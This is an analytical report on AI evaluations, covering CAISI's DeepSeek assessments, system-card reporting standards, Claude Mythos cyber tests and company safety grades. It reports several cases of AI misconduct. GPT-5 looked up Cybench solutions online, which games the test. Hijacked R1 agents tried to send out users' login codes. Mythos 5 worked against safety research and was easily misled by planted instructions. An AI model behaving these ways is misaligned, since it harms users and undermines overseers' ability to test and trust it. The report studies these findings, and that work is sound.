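Ratios such as "four times as many" don't show how common the behaviour was. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates for V3.1 as 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the US models. A customer working in English would therefore see about twice the US rate, though both rates are low. The hijacking results look serious in absolute terms as well. R1 tried to send out users' two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models, though the tests were run in a simulated environment.

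In December, CAISI published the scores of several of these models on eight of the performance benchmarks, in a report on another Chinese model:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6% | 66.7% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5% | 46.9% | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 63.0% | 66.7% | 42.6% | 54.8% |
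| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8% | 90.2% | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7% | 83.8% | 77.7% | 82.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9% | 78.8% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8% | 82.2% | 82.3% | 86.2% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9% | 66.7% | 72.9% | 77.6% |

The American lead in cybersecurity was large, and NIST's announcement understated it. The announcement said the best US model solved "over 20% more" software and cyber tasks. That is about right for SWE-bench Verified, but on the two cyber tests the best US model solved over 80% more.

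CAISI reviewed transcripts of agents attempting Cybench's 40 tasks and found three instances in which GPT-5 had illegitimately looked up a solution online. It found none for R1 or R1-0528. The three instances would account for at most 7.5 of the 33.5 points between GPT-5 and V3.1, and for less if GPT-5 attempted each task more than once.

### "American AI dominates"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the announcement that the report was clear "that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

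CAISI was more careful in the technical report. It wrote that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general", and that its measurements had known methodological limitations, as the trade site MeriTalk noted. CAISI also called the results preliminary. A politician needn't repeat every disclaimer, but Lutnick claimed the general superiority that CAISI had declined to assert.

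His claim is fair for cybersecurity but describes the rest of the table poorly. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight tests, though by a tiny margin on GPQA, and beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on six. A US model still had the best score in every row, usually GPT-5. A study of one Chinese company also can't show that "foreign AI" in general is dangerous, since CAISI tested no models from France or Canada, for example.

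Lutnick had used the gap between DeepSeek and the American models to celebrate American policy. Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, accepted CAISI's findings but concluded that US export controls on chips were insufficient and that Washington should broaden them. In *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), he pointed out that DeepSeek was nearly level in science and mathematics and had improved a great deal despite the controls.

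### Hartford's objections

The sharpest named critic was Eric Hartford, who makes and releases uncensored AI models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the report a "hit piece" and stressed that CAISI had found no spyware or back doors in the models. NIST didn't claim otherwise in its announcement, but the announcement discusses national security so soon after the models' susceptibility to attack that a hurried reader could easily think it was about spying.

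Hartford complained that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, and asked where Llama and Mistral were. He overlooked gpt-oss, one of the reference models. But his objection is partly right, because someone choosing a model to run on their own servers needs to compare DeepSeek with gpt-oss, and NIST's announcement gives the hijacking and jailbreaking results only for US models as a group.

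He also distinguished three ways of using DeepSeek that he thought the report conflated. People who use DeepSeek's own app send their data to China, those who download the weights can keep all their data on their own computers, and those who use a third-party host have to trust that host. According to Ticong, CAISI ran the weights locally, so its security results describe the model without any protections a hosting company might add. The results are therefore well suited to people who run the weights themselves, but less informative about the app, where the privacy risk is greatest.

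The choice of host may affect political answers too. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of a mostly Western group of models, but the answers from the copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about sensitive topics in American politics, neither version differed consistently from the group. Ticong had inferred from CAISI's local tests that the censorship was built into the model. Both findings can be right if Amazon's service changes the model's behaviour. A buyer shouldn't assume that results for one deployment carry over to another.

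Hartford's complaint that nobody tested American models for American bias is fair, and the Action Plan explains the omission. FDD, the think tank that had welcomed CAISI's findings, later reported a related problem in American models. FDD (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on three international conflicts, told them to cite their sources, and found what it called state-aligned propaganda in 57% of the answers. The top sources it flagged ranged from Pravda and China Daily to Al Jazeera, so the percentage depends heavily on which outlets one counts as propaganda.

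### Cheaper, or more expensive?

NIST's announcement put the cost finding under the heading that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". The comparison involved only one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI chose a smaller model to match V3.1's performance and acknowledged that the match was imperfect. Comparing costs this way is sensible, because a model with a low price per token (the unit of text companies charge for) can still cost more if it needs far more tokens. But a result for one cheap American model doesn't show that American models are cheaper in general. MeriTalk also misreported the finding that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less, saying that DeepSeek cost 35% more when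 the correct figure is about 54%.

By May 2026 the cost comparison had mostly reversed. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and looked for US models with similar public benchmark scores and token prices, but only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks compared, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI stated plainly in its key findings that V4 was more cost efficient than other models of similar capability.

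CAISI's cost figures cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out money spent on failures. At the developers' own prices, which CAISI used, V4 cost 2.3 times as much as GPT-5.4 mini for uncached input, about a fifth as much for cached input, and 23% less for output, so the saving depends on the kind of work. The figures also don't cover a US company that avoids DeepSeek's own service for security reasons and instead pays another host or buys its own hardware.

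### A better-designed test

CAISI made the capability results in its May report more credible by fixing its overall benchmark suite before it saw the results and by including two tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on directly. One was ARC-AGI-2, a semi-private set of abstract puzzles that belongs to ARC Prize. The other was PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. The report covered only capability and cost, so it neither repeated nor withdrew the earlier claims about DeepSeek's security and political answers.

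CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond to rule out a faulty installation like the one that halved GLM-4.6's score at the worst host. But GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so it can't show whether the agent software suited V4. CAISI ran every model's coding and cyber tasks with the same simple agent and token budgets, which makes the comparison even but may not produce each model's best performance.

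| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (coding) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (puzzles) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
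| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

The combined score comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. An exam that half the class passes might be hard, or the class might be weak. With enough students and questions, a statistician can estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. If model i has ability θ and task j has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

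P(i solves j) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ_j − θ_i))

This is the formula that Chatbot Arena uses, with a task in place of the opposing model. CAISI fitted it to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of five fields and to each benchmark within a field. It then scaled the scores so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time, and Opus 4.6 should succeed 76% of the time.

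CAISI plotted the scores against release dates. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, so V4 was about eight months behind.

DeepSeek's own technical report suggested a much smaller lag, with V4 about equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI illustrated the disagreement with a two-panel figure, in which V4 is roughly level with the American models on benchmarks that DeepSeek selected and reported, but well behind them on benchmarks from CAISI's suite.

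The figure is good evidence that a developer's choice of tests can change the apparent ranking, but CAISI also chose which results to show in it. According to the caption, the second panel shows benchmarks "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". CAISI names three in the text: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. It had committed to the full suite in advance, but it evidently chose the benchmarks for that panel after seeing the results. In the full table, which CAISI also published, V4 beats Opus 4.6 on four of nine benchmarks, trails it by one point on GPQA Diamond and five on SWE-bench Verified, and trails it by 14 to 17 points on the three named in the text.

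### How firm is the lag?

CAISI gives V4's combined score a margin of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 scored about 800 and the best American score rose to 1260 over the next eight months, the frontier was rising by about 57 points a month. The margin therefore equals only about two weeks of progress and matters far less than the choice of benchmarks.

If the five fields are weighted equally, the three tests on which V4 trailed badly make up half of its results. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning each rest on a single benchmark, and CAISI estimated V4's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. There is a good argument for letting these tests dominate, since leading models score 92–100% in mathematics and can differ little there. But using a single score assumes that models vary along one scale of ability, and V4's strong mathematics and weak puzzle-solving fit that assumption badly. Less than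 two weeks before the report, Lambert (2026) warned in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as one "distance" conceals which capabilities the models have.

CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity, the nearest match was Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months. Yet GLM-5.2 was within about two points of V4 on seven of the eight benchmarks with listed scores for both, and it did worse than V4 on two of them. The exception was CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% against V4's estimated 32%. Such small differences seem unlikely to amount to four months of American progress, the time between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. CAISI had also changed the tests. The July report lists no results for ARC-AGI-2, one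 of V4's worst benchmarks, and adds a new cyber test, so some of the apparent catching up may come from the new suite.

Independent work supports a lag of several months. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks with public data and code, puts open models 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. The larger lag on private tests fits CAISI's account of V4, though it could arise either because developers tune their models to public tests or because private tests happen to cover different skills.

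Whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing or shrinking is less certain. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, interpreted CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* made the same claim in its headline. In its written findings, CAISI says only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity had shrunk during 2026. These results cover different groups of models and different skills, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they are a poor basis for a headline about a national race.

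### The "CCP alignment score"

CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how difficult it is to quantify political bias. CAISI asked models questions on subjects sensitive in China and calculated the average percentage of CCP talking points that each answer agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and very little in Spanish and Arabic. The breakdown by language is the most useful part, because a company can use it to see which users would encounter the problem.

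CAISI calls the result a measure of censorship, but agreeing with talking points is different from being censored. A model that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre is censored, yet it may not agree with any talking point. A model can also agree with a government on something that is true. NIST's September announcement had referred to "inaccurate and misleading" narratives, a narrower category than talking points. To judge the score, an outsider would need the list of talking points and the rules for deciding when an answer agrees with one.

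The scores also depend on the questions. CAISI warned readers not to compare the December scores with those from September because it had since enlarged the question set. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, ran a narrower test of seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims. The chatbots failed to debunk them 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek's *Study: Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026). NewsGuard's 53%, Kimi's 26% and V3.1's 5% all appear in reports that Chinese models spread party propaganda, but none of these figures measures how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

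### "Woke AI" and the companies' own tests

American politicians were also worried about the politics of American models. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which made ideological neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. Abdu and Jacobs cite the order as a sign that there are politics behind evaluations that seem technical. They say companies also use these evaluations to advertise, and countries use them to "assert their dominance".

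OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias that autumn. Both companies had a commercial reason to look neutral at the time, but that doesn't establish why they did the work. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from left-leaning to right-leaning, and had a model grade the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage or political opinions stated as the chatbot's own. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. Outsiders couldn't check that estimate because it came from private conversations.

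Anthropic gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as asking for an essay in favour of each party's policy, and graded whether the two answers were equally helpful. It reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly higher than its own Claude models. Anthropic also released the prompts and grading instructions, so anyone could repeat the test.

Treating two American parties equally is only one kind of neutrality, and a model could do so while being wrong about both. The political scientist Paul Röttger of Bocconi University argued in a September 2025 talk, listed by CPSS (2025), that political bias in language models is hard to measure and that most of the evidence so far deserves scepticism. His own test, IssueBench, examines how models write about political issues in response to realistic requests. Anthropic and OpenAI also used their own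 models as the main graders, and a grader may miss a slant it shares with the model under test. A sceptic can check for this problem by using Anthropic's published materials to run the same prompts with a different grader.

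## Dangerous-capability results in developers' system cards

Dangerous-capability evaluations differ from most of the tests described so far because a lower score usually helps the company that publishes it. A developer that wants to release a model would like to find that it gives little help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a half-hearted test makes that result easy to get. The developer normally publishes the results in a system card on launch day, after deciding to release the model. In April 2026, however, Anthropic published alarming results about a model it was keeping from the public, and critics accused it of using the danger as an advertisement.

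### The STREAM reporting standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It resembles CONSORT, the checklist medical researchers use to report clinical trials. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society, and arrived at 28 criteria in six categories. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion by thoroughly describing a poor test.

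*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), by three of STREAM's co-authors, compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. The reports were all published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The last column below gives an example of the paper's findings in each category.

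| Category | What readers should learn | Finding from spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which danger the test concerns, which scores would signal it or rule it out, and a sample question | No report had a sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, and how the developer marked the answers | OpenAI clearly explained how it had turned one multiple-choice test into an open-ended one |
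| Elicitation | The model version, the safeguards in force, and the prompts, tools and effort | No report had full details of elicitation |
| Performance | Typical or best results, number of runs and margin of error | Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for a virology test that all three used |
| Baseline | How people did on the test, or why there is no such comparison | OpenAI and Anthropic gave experts' scores for the virology test, but Google did not |
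| Interpretation | The developer's conclusion, what would have changed it, and any disagreements | No developer stated concretely what would have changed its conclusion |

Each criterion has minimum elements and further ones. A report with the minimum elements partially satisfies the criterion, and a report that also has all or most of the further ones satisfies it. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored the report separately, then all three resolved any disagreements, in a few cases by majority vote. They invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalising the scores.

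Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A report combining the best practices of all three developers' reports would have met 16 of the 23 at least partially, including eight fully. None of the reports met the other seven even partially. The individual reports met far fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best-reported test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19.

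These counts give every criterion the same weight, although an unexplained grading method usually matters less than an unknown model version. The companies were also among the more open ones, because Reed and colleagues excluded others that had published no report for their flagship model, or too little to score.

### What the missing details would change

A model can score low on a dangerous-capability test because it lacks the ability, because the testers didn't try hard enough to bring it out, or because its safeguards made it refuse. Only a lack of ability gives lasting reassurance. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer who reports only results with safeguards on can make a model appear less dangerous than it would be once somebody finds a jailbreak. Readers need results without safeguards to judge what the model can do, and a separate test of the safeguards to judge how well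 they work.

The format of a test's questions can hide progress between models. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In OpenAI's version, the models picked one answer from several, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments. SecureBio published its method after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI couldn't have known that SecureBio would recommend the harder format. But OpenAI could have warned that the easier version might have reached its limit.

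Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed readers that the model had improved but not whether it was capable enough to be a concern. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores to Google's chart, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Developers often treat performance below expert level as a reason to rule out a risk, and Gemini was not clearly below that level on any test. The virology comparison favors Gemini, though, because the experts took SecureBio's harder version of the test, as Reed and colleagues note in their caption.

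A model that beats experts on written questions may still give a novice little practical help. Some developers therefore also run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. STREAM's first version doesn't cover these studies.

A developer that hasn't fixed thresholds in advance can find a reason to discount almost any bad score. Anthropic gave thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for internal use, but neither explained which combination of results would have led it to rate the model as riskier. Reed and colleagues ask developers to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk. Developers could revise the set as they learn more, and it wouldn't be binding, since they may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole.

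### When secrecy is justified

Developers can reasonably withhold some details of these evaluations. A detailed account of how testers elicited a model's best performance could help attackers do the same, and competitors could also learn from it. Published test questions can reveal sensitive information or end up in training data.

These concerns justify less secrecy than developers have used. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons and published none of them, so an outsider can't tell whether the questions required simple facts or planning and reasoning. Even one redacted question would have helped, and OpenAI had published redacted questions of this kind in 2024. STREAM lets a developer give the full details of its elicitation methods to an independent body, such as a government institute, which then states publicly that it has checked them. The developer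 gets the same credit as for publishing the details.

Security concerns don't justify leaving out the number of questions, the experts' scores or the margin of error, since none of these would help anyone build a weapon. Developers may instead omit them out of haste, because they write system cards on commercial schedules. They could add many of the missing items by copying a few figures from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

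### Who tested the model, and on what terms

Readers also need to know about the testers. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine items, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports came from developers and independent bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

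The reports scored highest on limitations (an average of 1.30) and on what the testers had evaluated (1.25). They averaged 0.35 on the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 on the integrity of the process, which covers how the organisation chose and paid the testers. Only three reports included anything on integrity, and it mostly concerned people hired for human baselines, not the testers. Every report in the sample from METR and AISI, which are independent of the developers, scored zero on that item. Scores could also vary widely within one company, as the averages for Google's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

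None of the 20 reports stated when its findings would no longer apply, for example after further training or a change in the model's tools. This matters because AISI's first results for Claude Mythos Preview were out of date within a few weeks.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said its model Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic, one had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

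Anthropic limited access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The system card was 244 pages long and, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it had not put on general sale.

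Most of the flaws were unrepaired, so Anthropic couldn't describe them. For many, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the wording hasn't changed. This proves what Anthropic had written in April, but not how serious the flaws were. A developer could use the same method to commit to secret test questions or release thresholds.

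### The critics

According to his page *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier told an interviewer that the noise around Mythos was mostly "marketing hype" and that many smaller models were just as capable. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport noted that Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best. He called this solid incremental progress.

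The day after the announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the testers had switched off a layer of protection that real software has, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that the model was only incrementally better than other recent ones. He felt "that we were played", though he agreed that the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and security. A month later, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he added that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

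Others, including Mohammad Ahmad in WVU's *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat* (2026), argued that Mythos was a real threat but did not fundamentally change cybersecurity.

### What AISI found

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, making it the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It also solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles. Before April 2025, no model had solved any puzzles at that level.

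AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, which had no active defenders and few of the usual defensive tools. It did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access for it, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This supports Marcus's complaint that the tests were easier than real life. But AISI limited how much text the model could process, and performance was still improving when the model reached that limit. An attacker with more money might therefore get better results than AISI did.

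Press reports differed in how much of this they included. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* mentioned the limits in its headline and opening. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, attributed the word “unprecedented” to AISI, although AISI's post does not use it.

Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the new version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because luck alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in four. The success on the second simulation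 makes a real improvement more likely.

Anthropic's partners were apparently using the newer version, so AISI's first published results described a weaker model than the one in use. The opposite happened with Llama 4, where testers found that the leaderboard model was stronger than the one the public got. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, understating what a model can do is more worrying than overstating it.

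### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Epoch AI collected the public evidence in June. Its analysis, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), separates two skills that Anthropic had combined in its announcement: finding a flaw in software and turning a known flaw into a working attack.

On the second skill, the evidence favours Anthropic. Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into a single index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results for the early version of Mythos, or at benchmarks that both models had nearly maxed out. Epoch took some of the scores from developers' own system cards, so the index isn't fully independent of the companies. But much of the measured improvement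 came from AISI's simulations, two recent attack-writing benchmarks and one of Anthropic's own tests.

Newport's comparison apparently used CyberGym, the benchmark Anthropic cited in its announcement. Epoch considers CyberGym close to saturated, so it can't show how far ahead a very strong model is. But Epoch also notes that Anthropic's system card for a later model puts Opus 4.6 at 74%, which would cut the gap from 16.5 points to about nine.

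It is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of them with the same budget. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw someone has already located is easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't establish Schneier's claim that smaller models are just as capable.

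The best test of the leap may be curl, a widely used program for transferring data, which its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools. Epoch thinks Mythos's practical advantage in this area is that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves human experts' time. The curl maintainers agreed that there weren't many false alarms, although four out of five counts somewhat against Epoch's argument.

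Marcus can also be right about the trend without Mythos being safe. The index he cited measures general AI ability, and a model can be near the trend there but well ahead in cybersecurity. The forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good* points out that the same progress looks steady on that index and explosive on METR's chart, so the choice of scale affects what counts as a jump. A model exactly on trend can also be the first to complete an attack that defenders were relying on AI being unable to carry out.

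### A true warning can also sell

Under this report's definition, even an accurate result can be used promotionally. Security teams would pay for the same skill that makes Mythos dangerous. Anthropic attributed that skill to the model's general coding ability and published record coding scores in the same announcement. It also said that partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out. And it said that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", a political message that the warning about Mythos made more urgent.

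*Against credulous AI hype*, which discusses Mythos, argues that people should read model releases and their documentation as advertising to customers and investors, while accepting that not everything in them is false. This argument is a good reason to wait for outside checks, but it can't replace them. The checks on Mythos support a large advance in exploiting flaws but leave open how large the advance in finding them was. Anthropic's staff gave the advance in exploiting flaws as a main reason for the restricted release, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. The critics' arguments mostly concern how big the advance was, and don't show that Anthropic disbelieved its own warning.

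The warning also had disadvantages for Anthropic, which gave up general sales of its best model for a time. After Anthropic released two successors in June, the US government issued an export-control order citing national security, and Anthropic shut both models down for all users, according to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Simula doesn't blame the order on Anthropic's warnings. Still, a company that exaggerates a danger to attract customers also risks drawing the attention of regulators.

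Anthropic is easier to criticise for how it ended the restriction. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that by early June the company was widening the programme to about 200 organisations and telling customers that it needed stronger safeguards before a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this with the company's recent view that no existing safeguards were sufficient. The change isn't necessarily a contradiction, because Anthropic had said from the beginning that it hoped to release such models eventually. But the April announcement set no measurable standard for the safeguards, such as a required test result, so readers couldn't tell nine weeks later whether the safeguards had become good enough or Anthropic had become keener to sell.

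### Will system cards get worse?

There are good reasons to expect system cards to get worse. As models become more dangerous, an honest card is more likely to bring government action or public opposition, so developers have more to gain from playing down the risk. Faster releases leave less time for testing, and developers may test an earlier version instead of the one they release. They may keep more of their methods secret. They may also have AI systems write the cards and publish barely adequate drafts without rewriting them.

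Some factors could instead make system cards more diagnostic. AI systems can repeat experiments and read far more transcripts than human staff can. Companies may also take more care with cards that governments and rivals read closely.

In 2026, researchers at Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest results, because these depended on private methods, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, and had added a safeguard that lowers performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users.

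Their most serious complaint is that Anthropic reported worse safety results under a reassuring headline. AISI had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. Simula's summary doesn't give the underlying rates. The model was also worse at resisting malicious instructions planted in its input. A reader who trusted the headline would have missed the decline.

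Anthropic did, however, publish an outside tester's unfavourable result, and Simula judged its card more informative than OpenAI's and Google's about contamination and comparisons with competitors. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. In 2025, Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. But a detailed report can still lack a clear argument. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist complained of reading a 120-page document full of statistics and finding that the best defence of its conclusions was that its authors might have had other reasons they hadn't mentioned.

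The 2026 cards therefore show some of the predicted faults but do not yet establish a general decline. Scoring them against STREAM with Reed and colleagues' method would allow a direct comparison with spring 2025. Reviewers should include companies that publish little or nothing. If they criticize only the companies that disclose problems, the easiest way to avoid criticism is to disclose less. Legal reporting duties and safety grades for companies could weaken that incentive.

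## Safety grades for companies and models

Few people outside the field will read a 244-page system card, let alone compare documents from nine companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives them a quicker way to compare companies. The institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses the leading AI companies twice a year and gives each an American-style letter grade. In the fourth edition, from July 2026, no company scored above a C+.

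### How a company gets its letter

FLI sorts 37 indicators into six domains. Risk assessment covers the dangerous-capability tests a company ran and who checked them. The current harms domain combines scores on safety benchmarks with incidents, privacy and military use. The safety frameworks domain covers published policies for managing severe risks. Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Governance includes legal structure and whistleblower protections. Information sharing ranges from publishing system prompts to the company's stance on regulation.

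FLI's staff collect public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and send the nine companies a survey of 35 questions, which five answered this time. The staff then pass the evidence to seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance institute at Oxford. Each reviewer grades the domains closest to their expertise against an absolute standard, and decides how much each indicator should count. FLI converts the letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domain scores.

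| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
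| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
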